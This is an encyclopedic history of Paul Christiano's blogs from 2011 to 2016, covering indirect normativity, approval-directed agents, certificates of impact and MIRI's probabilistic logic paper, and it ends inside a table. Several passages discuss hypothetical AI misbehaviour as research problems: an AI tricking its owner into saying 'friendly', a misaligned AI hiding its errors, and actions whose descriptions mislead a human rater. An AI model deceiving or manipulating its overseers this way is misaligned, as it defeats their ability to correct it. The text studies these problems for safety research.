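# Paul Christiano's blog Ordinary Ideas, 2011 to 2016: its history and context

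## The blog, its author and the companion blog Rational Altruist

The American computer scientist Paul Christiano posted technical and philosophical notes about artificial intelligence (AI) on his WordPress blog, Ordinary Ideas, from 2011 to 2016. He was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) when the blog began, and a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, for most of the years that followed. The notes belong to the early literature on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, which writers at the time more often called "Friendly AI" or "the AI control problem".

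Three posts illustrate the blog's range. *Hazards for formal specifications*, dated 15 December 2011 and the earliest post found, describes ways in which a mathematical definition of a human being can go wrong. *A formalization of indirect normativity*, posted on 21 April 2012, is Christiano's attempt to state a goal for an AI using a simulated human. The last major post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), returns to his concerns from 2011. Christiano later listed it as related reading for *Better priors as a safety problem*, an essay about neural networks.

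In 2011 the few people who wrote about alignment met in a handful of places. The busiest was LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started in 2009. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University.

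Two 2012 papers show where the argument stood at these institutes. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone will not make a machine well-meaning. At the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used thought experiments from moral philosophy and findings from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Together, the papers imply that people must give a machine its goal without knowing how to write that goal down. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended "ideal preference" theories, which are based on what people would want under better conditions. In his 2012 post, Christiano tried to make an idea of this kind precise.

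Outsiders were only beginning to take notice. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a post about the Singularity Institute's work in 2012. According to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky and the science advisors Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei met with MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy, and Karnofsky had a similar meeting in 2014.

### Christiano from 2010 to 2017

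Christiano came to AI from mathematics and theoretical computer science. He won a silver medal with the United States team at the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad. At MIT he did research on data structures, quantum cryptography and combinatorial optimization, and he graduated in mathematics in 2012. By then he had been writing on LessWrong for some time. He posted *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* there as paulfchristiano on 20 December 2010, almost a year before the first known post on Ordinary Ideas, and Yudkowsky commented on it. Christiano also visited FHI, where he wrote most of the April 2012 essay.

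Christiano's doctoral adviser at Berkeley was Umesh Vazirani, a theorist of algorithms and quantum computing. In the introduction to an interview of 23 March 2014, *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, Stafforini (2014) gave Christiano's academic interests as algorithms and quantum computing, and placed his writing for effective altruists, much of it about the far future, "outside academia". So alignment was not yet his academic field, and he wrote the blogs alongside a degree in another subject. Stafforini also listed him as a Research Associate at MIRI, whose workshops he attended, and a Research Advisor at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Christiano also worked with Katja Grace on AI Impacts, a project about the future of AI, where they developed a preliminary method for comparing supercomputers with brains.

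Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 with a dissertation titled *Manipulation-resistant online learning*. Filan (2021) said in a podcast introduction that the degree was in learning theory and that Christiano went on to do alignment research at OpenAI. As of late 2026, Christiano is executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded in 2021, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

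### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

A reader of Ordinary Ideas needs two concepts from the mathematics of information. The first is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a program like "print 01 five hundred times" produces it. A thousand digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no such shortcut, and the shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. This is because there are 2^1000 strings of a thousand binary digits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten digits.

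A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, takes its second name from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who treated every possible program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program p of length |p| gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra binary digit halves the weight. The probability of seeing data x is then the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x:

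M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

(The definition admits only programs of which none is the opening stretch of another. That keeps the total from exceeding one.)

To predict the next digit, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and compares the weights of the programs that remain. Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs are left. One is 20 digits long and alternates forever. The other is 30 digits long, alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. The first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second, so the reasoner expects the next digit to be 0 with a probability of about 99.9 percent. The real prior covers infinitely many programs, but the relative weights of those that fit the data still depend only on their lengths.

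The prior has two well-known defects. No computer can calculate it, because no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print the right digits. It also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes a string's complexity by at most the length of a translating program. That length is fixed however long the string grows, but with little data it can be enough to decide the prediction. Pruss (2026) uses ravens to illustrate this for closely related priors. "All ravens are black" is a short description, so a population of a single colour gets a much higher probability than a mixed one, as someone who wants to learn from experience would hope. But the result depends on the language, and Pruss regards the choice of language as the big philosophical problem, since nobody knows which one "cuts nature exactly at the joints". In 2016 Christiano asked instead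 what sort of programs would end up with most of the weight.

### Rational Altruist

By January 2013 Christiano had a second blog, Rational Altruist, with the tagline "Adventures of a would-be do-gooder". It was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. The earliest post with a known date, *Replaceability*, appeared on 22 January 2013 and discussed a standard puzzle in the movement, how much good someone does by taking a job that another person would otherwise have filled. Stafforini, in *Blogs I like*, describes the blog as "in-depth essays about the far future" and regrets that it is defunct.

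The far future was a main theme. In *Why might the future be good?*, published on 27 February 2013, Christiano (2013) argued that how good a world turns out to be depends mostly on how much deliberate effort goes into making it good, even where that effort is small. He expected altruistic values to gain influence over time. If he is right, avoiding a disaster along the way is more pressing than making sure that altruism wins. In a later post, "Against moral advocacy", he similarly doubted that altruists should try to change society's long-term values, mainly because he thought success would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

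"We can probably influence the far future" was Christiano's reply to people who think planning more than a few decades ahead is pointless. Suppose there is a good chance that people will someday, perhaps long from now, have an opportunity to affect the distant future in a predictable way. Then anything that leaves them better equipped to use it, such as money invested today, already has a predictable, if indirect, long-term effect. The argument doesn't require anyone today to foresee the details, though a sceptic can still deny that such an opportunity will ever come, or that the money will reach people who use it well.

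Other posts dealt with money. *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013) discussed how altruists should invest. In *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* (5 May 2013), Christiano observed that donors who want approval, including their own, will favour projects that look good in retrospect over work whose results are slow or hard to measure. *Altruism and profit* (11 July 2013) responded to an objection he kept hearing, that if supporting new technology were worthwhile, companies would already be doing it, so altruists should look elsewhere. He gave five arguments against ruling out profitable projects. He called the matter an empirical question on which he was uncertain, but thought it "very unwise to take profitable opportunities off the table".

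After that he posted less. The blog's front page lists only five posts newer than "Altruism and profit", and they span sixteen months. One of them, *The golden rule* (2014), explains the ethics behind the rest. In it, Christiano traced his moral views to the maxim that one should treat others as one would wish to be treated, and asked how such a common principle had led him to such uncommon conclusions. He answered that he applied it to people who do not exist yet, giving their preference for coming into existence the same standing as his own. This leads to a strong concern for future generations and for the creation of new lives. He acknowledged that it is unclear what preferences a merely possible person can have.

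The newest post, *Certificates of impact* (Christiano, 2014), published on 15 November 2014, has had the most lasting influence. It proposed a market in good deeds. Whoever does something can issue a certificate for it, one per activity, and people in the scheme treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. Nothing changes unless people trade certificates, but trading lets a donor pay for work after it has succeeded instead of guessing beforehand, and lets funders with different priorities each buy what they value most. The EA Forum copy adds another benefit, which is that a charity's staff and donors have to agree openly on who was responsible for what before they sell anything. The scheme may not escape the bias Christiano had described in 2013, because buyers who judge with hindsight will also find it easiest to reward results they can measure.

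Christiano and Katja Grace tried certificates of impact on a small scale in 2015 with a project called The Impact Purchase. Years later, the health charity Noora Health auctioned a digital token, and the investor Paul Graham won with a bid worth $5.23 million at the time. According to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact* entry, bidders in that auction were paying for future work, whereas Christiano had meant buyers to pay for work already done.

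### How far the two blogs divided the work

Christiano wrote about AI on both blogs, and two of the last five posts on Rational Altruist are about it. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014), posted on 14 May 2014, argues that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the present, but that AI could change this. Heirs drift away from the wishes of those who leave them money, while machines can keep their owners' values and pass them on to the next machines. Whoever holds resources soon after human-level AI arrives might therefore shape events for a very long time.

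Christiano posted *Three impacts of machine intelligence* on 23 August 2014, the same day as "The golden rule". The copy on the Centre for Effective Altruism's website is dated 2013, which must be a mistake, since Christiano mentions "Humans Need Not Apply", a video from August 2014, as a recent talking point. He put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than one in five and expected three large consequences.

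Growth would speed up by a factor of ten or more. In the simplest version of the argument, a year of human research halves the cost of having a machine do some task. Once machines do the research, the next halving takes six months and the one after that three. These times add up to twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so progress becomes infinite within a year. Christiano did not believe this literally, because he expected diminishing returns, though only far beyond the human level. He pointed to history for support. The time the economy takes to double had fallen from more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago to about 150 in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. He granted that the last fifty years had departed from the trend.

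He also expected wages to fall a long way, and considered this his most robust prediction. Machines can make human work more valuable for a while, as carriages did for the work of horses, until the machines become good enough to replace it.

The remaining prediction was that human values would no longer be the only values shaping the future. Christiano's example was PepsiCo, which for now serves human interests because humans run it and must obey the law. If its management were automated, it might go on pursuing a corporate mission that no person cares about, and a few billion people could hardly supervise the equivalent of seven trillion knowledge workers. He considered this the most speculative of the three predictions, probably harmful, the easiest to prevent through coordination, and the most important in the long run.

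That last prediction is the alignment problem as an economist might describe it, without any attempt to explain how to give a machine the right values. The 2012 post on Ordinary Ideas was about that question. The two blogs therefore seem to have been divided by kind of question rather than by subject. Formal definitions and their failures went on Ordinary Ideas, while Rational Altruist covered what a person who wants to do good should expect and do. This reading is reasonable but tentative, because only three posts on Ordinary Ideas are well documented. The dates also fit it, since the known posts on Rational Altruist all fall in a gap between those on Ordinary Ideas.

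| Date | Blog | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2011 | Ordinary Ideas | *Hazards for formal specifications* |
| 21 April 2012 | Ordinary Ideas | *A formalization of indirect normativity* |
| 22 January 2013 | Rational Altruist | *Replaceability* |
| 27 February 2013 | Rational Altruist | *Why might the future be good?* |
| 5 May 2013 | Rational Altruist | *The efficiency of modern philanthropy* |
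| 11 July 2013 | Rational Altruist | *Altruism and profit* |
| 14 May 2014 | Rational Altruist | *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* |
| 23 August 2014 | Rational Altruist | *Three impacts of machine intelligence* and *The golden rule* |
| 15 November 2014 | Rational Altruist | *Certificates of impact* |
| 2016 | Ordinary Ideas | *What does the universal prior actually look like?* |

Christiano later replaced both blogs. He moved his alignment writing to an AI control blog on Medium, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and his general essays to a blog called Sideways View.

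### LessWrong as the place for discussion

Christiano posted long texts on his personal blog, but the readers were on LessWrong. He or someone else would post a short notice there with a link, and people would debate the text in the comments. In 2012 Christiano announced the indirect normativity essay this way, summarizing the basic idea and saying that it might interest the site's readers.

The certificates proposal is an example of this habit. Judging by the dates, Christiano seems to have tried the essay out on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 November 2014, five days before the blog version. A LessWrong link post, *Certificates of Impact*, followed on 11 November. One reader, who did not want to open an account on yet another website, posted a long and serious objection on LessWrong instead. The reader argued that Christiano had treated certificates like ordinary products, but people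 use products up, and nobody uses up a certificate. Certificates therefore resemble money, whose value can collapse when holders lose confidence, and the reader thought this had already happened to carbon credits. The reply was that "the money is gone, but the good is done," so a donor with an unsellable certificate is no worse off than a donor who has made a grant.

The critic then objected that somebody has to check that each deed really happened. A charity evaluator such as GiveWell vouches for very few organisations at a time, whereas a market open to everyone would need checking on a very large scale, under the same commercial pressures that had corrupted credit ratings. The replies dealt more with panics than with the cost of checking, although the objection about checking looks stronger.

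None of that exchange appears in the essay. Similarly, the 2012 proposal is on Ordinary Ideas, but much of the reader response to it is on LessWrong.

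## The 2012 proposal to define an AI's goal through a simulated human

Christiano wrote his April 2012 essay, "A formalization of indirect normativity", mostly at FHI. The title uses Bostrom's term for giving an AI its values by describing a process that would determine them, instead of listing them. One example, from the EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity*, is to specify whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano announced the essay on LessWrong at the request of a user called cousin_it. In that post he called the subject value extrapolation, which means working out what a person would value with more knowledge and reflection.

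The announcement included a practical argument that people facing a possible catastrophe should put their effort into surviving it, even if they might want to settle some philosophy before defining human values. They can leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule", who in Christiano's construction is a simulated human with almost unlimited time.

### How the construction works

The construction starts by specifying a particular human mathematically. Researchers record high-resolution data about a real person, such as the person's sensory input and responses. The definition then takes the emulation to be the simplest program that would reproduce those data. This specifies a program even if nobody ever finds it, just as "the largest prime below 10^1000" refers to one definite number whether or not anyone has computed it. Whether that program would be the human is a separate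 problem.

The definition next places the emulation in a hypothetical environment. Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 21*, a post for a LessWrong reading group on the book, the emulated person has a large amount of computing power and can make copies of himself. He could therefore run a research institute staffed by his copies, for thousands of years if he wanted to.

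Eventually he reaches a conclusion and enters it at a virtual terminal. What he enters is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The AI takes that function as its goal. In short:

- H = the shortest program that reproduces the recorded data
- U = the utility function that H enters after deliberating in the hypothetical environment
- the AI's choice = the action a with the highest expected value of U, written E[U(a)]

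No real computer could run this deliberation, but the AI doesn't need to run it. U is a fixed mathematical object, and the AI can have reasonable beliefs about it without calculating it. Similarly, nobody knows the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, but anyone can say that it is a 7 with a probability of one in ten. An AI would often know much more about U. It can be nearly certain, without simulating anybody, that a normal person would not conclude after long thought that everyone should die.

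An AI with an indirectly defined goal has reason to be careful and to learn more about human values. Suppose it could drain a lake to build a factory. From what it knows about people, it gives a 70 percent chance that U assigns the result +10 and a 30 percent chance that U assigns it −100, perhaps because the person would come to care a great deal about the animals in the lake. Leaving the lake alone counts as 0. Draining it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the AI leaves the lake alone, even though it thinks the person would probably approve of the factory. It would do better still if it could settle the question by studying human values for a while, even if the delay reduced the value of the outcome by 1. It would then drain the lake only if it learned that U favoured doing so, and the expected value would be 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

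*Superintelligence 21* compares this to helping a friend by acting on a best guess about what she needs while trying to find out more. The post also explains why deceiving people would not help such an AI. A system rewarded whenever its owner says "friendly" has an incentive to make the owner say it as often as possible, by trickery if necessary. If an AI instead treats the word as evidence about something else, trickery only makes that evidence less informative. The same holds for U, because nothing the AI does to the real person can change the data that researchers have already recorded.

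### What Christiano claimed for it

Christiano thought the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a "not terrible" goal, though not an adequate solution to the AI control problem. By "not terrible" he meant that the goal doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without any restrictions. "Maximize the number of smiling faces", by contrast, is fairly precise, but a powerful AI that pursued it without limits would be a disaster. "Do what is good" doesn't sound disastrous, but nobody can write it as a program.

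On LessWrong he was blunter, and told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values. The two statements are compatible, since a goal can avoid obvious disaster and still be far too risky to use. His proposal was exact enough for people to criticize in detail.

The proposal never acquired a settled name. A LessWrong user who had often heard it called "Paul-Boxing" asked whether there was a standard term. Christiano apologized for never naming it and said the details had changed a good deal since. He distinguished two ideas in the essay. The first was to put a human in a box and model how the person's outputs depend on the inputs. Bostrom called this "the crypt", a name Christiano found unflattering. By then, Christiano thought the box had never really been necessary. The second idea was to find out what someone would value by specifying what that person would do in a favourable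 environment. Christiano called this "explicit" extrapolation and thought it was probably the more important of the two.

### Would the simulated person stay sane and wise?

The simulated person in Christiano's proposal spends an immense time in circumstances no human has experienced. The designer of a later AI goal raised this point when a LessWrong reader asked how that goal compared with Christiano's essay. The designer asked whether emulated people would grow wiser, keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane, or turn into different people whose values no longer matched the originals', and added that even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws. Christiano's emulation keeps all of the person's biases, whereas the later design follows only correct reasoning from the standards the person implicitly appeals to when reflecting. It starts from a complete causal model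 of the person's brain to identify those standards, and it relies on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true.

The reader who had asked for the comparison liked Christiano's version because it takes no position on metaethics. This is an advantage because the later design goes wrong from the start if its metaethical theory is wrong, while an emulated person who holds a mistaken theory can change his mind. Christiano also intended the deliberation to last until its results stopped changing, but a person, or a million copies of him, could reach a mistaken conclusion and stick with it.

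Christiano came to take the problem seriously himself. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay he had published by early 2015, he wrote that thinking for a very long time, or finding himself inside a thought experiment, might change his priorities. He might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. The person in the 2012 construction would in fact be living in one. Christiano considered the problem particularly severe for his own proposal, which involved "a truly outlandish process of reflection".

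An alternative is to skip the deliberation and infer people's values from what they already do. A researcher defended this approach in a long exchange with Christiano. In one of the researcher's examples, someone chooses a homeopathic pill when rushed, but would choose conventional medicine given time to consider the evidence. A good method of inference would treat the first choice as a mistake and the second as a sign of what the person wants. Christiano doubted that people have fixed preferences and merely pursue them badly. A person may consist of several processes with different goals, which may change over time or depend on the options available. He gave the example of a committee that has not yet found a good compromise. He did not see how anyone could infer the compromise from the committee's present decisions without working out how its members would deliberate, which is the step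 this approach was meant to skip.

### Can an AI predict the result?

The same researcher thought indirect normativity was worth exploring but worried that exact prediction might be impossible, and that it is hard to say what counts as a valid approximate prediction without first solving the problem of specifying goals in some other way. Christiano agreed that exact prediction was impossible. He replied that the AI should maximize the expected value of U given its uncertainty about U, as in the lake example, so nobody has to define a separate notion of approximation.

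This defines the goal, but the AI still has to guess well what the simulated person would conclude. Its guesses would probably be good on matters where almost any reflective person would agree. On stranger questions, such as how many minds there should be or what they should be like, present-day human behaviour offers few clues to what a person would conclude after a thousand years of thought. An AI that is very uncertain about such questions may act cautiously, but only if it recognizes which actions are cautious.

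Others pointed out that minds are fragile, so a small error in the emulation might ruin it. A reply in the discussion about names argued that this fragility makes the right model easier to specify, because if a slightly wrong model of a person soon makes bad predictions, the recorded data will quickly rule it out.

### The blackmail objection

In a later LessWrong thread, a user raised an objection they called only X. The user reported having just discussed X with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious. They didn't describe it because it involved "basilisks", which Yudkowsky did not want people to discuss on the site. A basilisk is an idea that can harm someone merely because they think about it. In the best-known version, a person who imagines a possible future AI in enough detail gives that AI a reason to threaten them.

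The author said there was only one obvious way to combine this with Christiano's proposal, and probably had the following in mind. The emulated person has enormous computing power and a lot of time, so he is likely to think in detail about other powerful minds, including hostile ones. If he becomes convinced that one of them would carry out a threat, he may give in and enter a utility function that serves it. The AI outside would then adopt that function as its goal.

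One commenter replied that blackmail could compromise many kinds of AI, not only those with indirectly defined goals, and that participants in MIRI workshops were already looking for ways to reason that leave a blackmailer with nothing to gain. This is a fair point about other designs, but it doesn't make Christiano's proposal any safer. Another commenter, who had a similar proposal involving a team of emulated researchers, argued that such a team could notice any danger that people can notice now and could refuse to bargain with anyone until it understood bargaining well enough, so only problems that nobody can solve would be fatal. This reply works if the researchers recognize the danger before they start thinking about a mind that might blackmail them, but a single person alone with a very fast computer might not recognize it in time.

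A related discussion concerned the risk that the AI itself would influence the answer. If the people in the simulation reason about what the AI will do with their answer, the AI's way of choosing influences what they write, and might lead them to write a goal that is easy to satisfy. One reply was that they can avoid this by not considering the AI at all. But as the critic pointed out, this is only a precaution, and they might drop it once they felt powerful enough to do so safely.

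Interest in the idea continued despite these objections. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, written at the organization Orthogonal, sets out the mathematics of QACI, a scheme with a similar structure. In one informal account, a trustworthy human receives a rock engraved with a long secret key, which helps an ideal reasoner identify that person in data about the world. The reasoner then predicts what a very long chain of copies of the person would answer if asked for the best goal to pursue.

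### From goals to approval

By early 2015 Christiano was working on a less ambitious approach. *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer named Hugh and an AI named Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything. As in 2012, the AI acts on a guess about what a human would conclude in a hypothetical situation, but the human now judges one action instead of designing a goal for the whole future.

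This needs much less reflection. Christiano noted in *Abstract approval-direction* that a person would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows, and become someone radically different, to judge a future that lasts billions of years. The person needs to know only what the AI knows to judge its action. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond. Long enough reflection might reveal which, but the AI can't use an answer it can't predict. The overseer only needs to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence.

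*Indirect decision theory* extended the argument to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An AI that pursues a utility function over possible worlds needs to know how good the world would be if it took a given action, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret that "if". Christiano replaced U, a rating of worlds, with U′, a rating of actions, and defined both as the judgment he would reach after idealized reflection. The question of how to interpret "if" is then left to the reflection, so the designers don't have to answer it in advance. He admitted that this felt "like a bit of a cheat", but thought the feeling was an illusion.

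The way Hugh assigns ratings affects how much risk Arthur takes. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that Hugh penalize a wrong crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. For instance, if Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting, waiting has the higher expected rating, so Arthur waits.

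Christiano's main argument for the new approach was that its failures would be milder. An AI with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide the error. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does a mediocre job, and someone notices. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on plans that look good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano hoped to raise that limit gradually, with each generation of AI helping people to oversee the next.

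This approach has its own weakness, because an AI that searches for highly rated actions may find one whose description alone misleads the person rating it. Christiano acknowledged in *Abstract approval-direction* that some researchers regarded this as a deal-breaker. He preferred to train systems on real human judgments, which meant replacing a very long hypothetical period of thought with perhaps a week of work by people and their AI assistants. He wrote that it was a big open question whether this would leave people well enough informed. But his scheme, unlike the 2012 proposal, was in his words "something we could literally build today".

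### The AI control blog

The new approach also came with a new blog. Christiano put *Approval directed agents* on Medium as an experiment, because readers could comment on individual sentences there. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group post from about 2 February 2015, already quotes the essay, so the writing on Medium that grew into the AI control blog had begun by then. *Indirect decision theory* followed about a month later. *Superintelligence 25*, posted four weeks after *Superintelligence 21*, mentions that Christiano had made the argument of *Indirect decision theory* that same day.

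The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the blog. Its page for the grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), gives the amount as $50,000. Christiano proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if the operator had taken part in the decision. The institute published the page in 2023 but probably made the award as part of its 2015 program. In the announcement of that program, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute expected most of the 37 funded teams to start by September 2015. If the grant was part of that program, the blog began before the money arrived.

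An index under Christiano's username, paulfchristiano, lists 41 posts on the AI control blog. Many titles concern the training of real systems, such as "Reward engineering", "Efficient feedback" and "Apprenticeship learning and mimicry". Christiano also changed his mind about how approval-directed agents could be built. He first wrote that a search that treats AI designs as black boxes probably couldn't produce them. In notes he added to the essay, apparently in 2015 or 2016, he withdrew this and said the approach could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed four new alignment posts by Christiano, including one on reward engineering, and reported that he had joined OpenAI as an intern.

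By 2015, Christiano was publishing his proposals for building a safe AI on Medium instead of Ordinary Ideas. He returned to the older blog in 2016 to write about the universal prior.

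## Christiano at the MIRI workshops, 2012 to 2016

From 11 to 18 November 2012, seven months after he posted the essay on indirect normativity, Christiano attended a workshop in Berkeley on a problem in mathematical logic. The Singularity Institute, which was about to become MIRI, held the workshop. According to MIRI (2013), the four participants were Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google.

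Their problem was how an AI could trust a new version of itself. The obvious procedure is for the AI to switch to new code only if it can prove that the new code reasons soundly. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system can prove the soundness of weaker systems but not its own, so an AI that followed this procedure would lose some mathematical strength with every rewrite. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

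In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) recounted that Christiano arrived at the week-long workshop with an idea, and the group spent the following days proving that "version after version of Paul's idea couldn't work" or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop should have ended, they had a version that looked as if it might work. They had kept going because it seemed to them that a rational agent should somehow be able to reason about itself. Yudkowsky thought they would otherwise have produced just another batch of impossibility results.

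The workshop also changed MIRI's plans. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that it had been an experiment and that its success suggested holding more. MIRI held five workshops in 2013, the year it turned from outreach to research.

### Probability in place of truth

On 22 March 2013, the group released a draft paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic", with Christiano as lead author. The paper concerns a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s. If a language could define truth for its own sentences, someone could use it to write "this sentence is not true", which would be true if false and false if true. A consistent language expressive enough to construct such sentences therefore cannot define its own truth.

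The excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) covers two standard responses. The first is to define truth for one language inside a richer one, whose own truth must be defined in a still richer one. The second is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false, but this leaves a great many ordinary statements about the system itself undefined, and the language cannot test which ones.

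Christiano's alternative was to give sentences probabilities. These have to be coherent, which means that they must come from some way of spreading probability over all the mathematical worlds in which the system's axioms hold. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, so theorems get 1 and contradictions get 0. The authors then add a symbol to the language that stands for the system's own probabilities. In the formula below, P(φ) is the probability that the system actually gives to a sentence φ, and P('φ') is the way the system refers to that number in its own language. For all fractions a and b:

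if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

A variant of the liar sentence shows how this works. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below one half". (A standard result in logic, the diagonal lemma, guarantees that such a sentence exists.)

- If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain that G is true, so P(G) would have to be 1.
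- If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that the probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the system is certain that the probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and so on. None of these intervals settles whether it is below one half, so no contradiction follows.

The same reasoning rules out every other value above or below one half. The system also cannot know its own probability exactly. If it were certain that the value was exactly one half, it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0. Instead, it gives a 50 percent chance that the value is very slightly below one half and a 50 percent chance that it is one half or very slightly above. Yudkowsky used 30 percent in his version of the puzzle. One LessWrong reader tried it on a friend studying physics,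 who guessed after two minutes that the answer should be a sharp spike at 30 percent.

The remaining step was to show that a single set of probabilities can satisfy the rule for every sentence at once. Each candidate set can be matched with all the coherent sets that are certain of the correct intervals for the candidate's numbers. A fixed-point theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that at least one candidate is among the sets matched with it, which means that it is certain of the correct intervals for its own numbers.

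### What the result leaves unsolved

The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI would need a computable version, and a worked example of an AI using it to modify itself, before anyone could call the Löbian obstacle solved. No program can meet the paper's conditions in full. As a commenter pointed out, no program that always gives an answer can even assign a probability above one half to every theorem of ordinary arithmetic and below one half to every sentence that arithmetic refutes.

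Other readers were disappointed that the rule runs in only one direction, from the actual probabilities to the system's beliefs about them. A co-author, apparently Christiano, replied that a slightly weaker converse follows. If the system assigns a nonzero chance to a probability lying between a and b, inclusive, then it does lie there. The system can therefore state that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70 percent, but not that it is exactly 70 percent. He found this acceptable because, as a programmer, he never relied on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

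Exact statements cause a worse problem. Let H be "the probability of H is below 1". If P(H) were below 1, the system would be certain of that, hence certain of H, and P(H) would be 1. So P(H) must be 1, and the system is certain of something false about itself. Christiano answered that the system can be wrong about itself by an infinitesimal amount, and that people outside the system can prove P(H) = 1 but the system cannot. He added that the system gives the general rule a probability of 0, even though it is certain of every instance. It must do so because anyone who accepts the general rule can use the argument about H to conclude that H is false.

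Another reader used a choice between two options to show that the result also doesn't tell an agent how to act. The example uses a sentence that states that its own probability is below 0.1, and which therefore has a probability of 0.1. Option A pays 10 if the sentence is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B pays 5. The paper's conditions allow an agent to be certain that it will choose B, and to believe that if it did choose A, the sentence would probably be true. A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, and nothing corrects the belief. A second reader had run into similar cases and traced them to the rule placing no limits on what the agent believes about actions it is sure not to take. This situation is too common to ignore, because any agent that compares options must consider some it will reject.

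A more basic objection was that nobody needs to solve the problem in advance, because an AI with sensible goals would refuse to modify itself until it had found its own solution. One reply was that an AI this cautious would do nothing useful, so people would instead build one that modifies itself well in practice for reasons nobody understands. Evolution produced humans in much the same way. This reply gives a good reason to want a theory of stable goals, but it doesn't show that the theory has to start from Löb's theorem.

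The paper won MIRI some attention from mathematicians. John Baez of the University of California, Riverside, wrote about it twice and came to a workshop that December. LessWrong readers checked the draft closely, and one noticed that a missing prime mark made the main theorem trivial by restricting it to sentences that don't mention probability. The proof established the stronger claim, and the authors corrected the theorem's statement within days. So8res later explained the paper step by step for other newcomers in a LessWrong post, *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, but admitted to not fully understanding the topology in the proof.

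### Later workshops and the 2014 report

MIRI planned its second workshop, from 3 to 24 April 2013, in two parts. The original four and eight others would work together until 11 April, and then the four would continue alone. The newcomers included Jacob Steinhardt from Stanford, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, and the logicians Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. The participants found a better version of the reflection rule and improved LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's code.

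MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Christiano at six workshops between 2012 and 2016, all of them in Berkeley:

| Date | Main subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | The Löbian obstacle | 4 |
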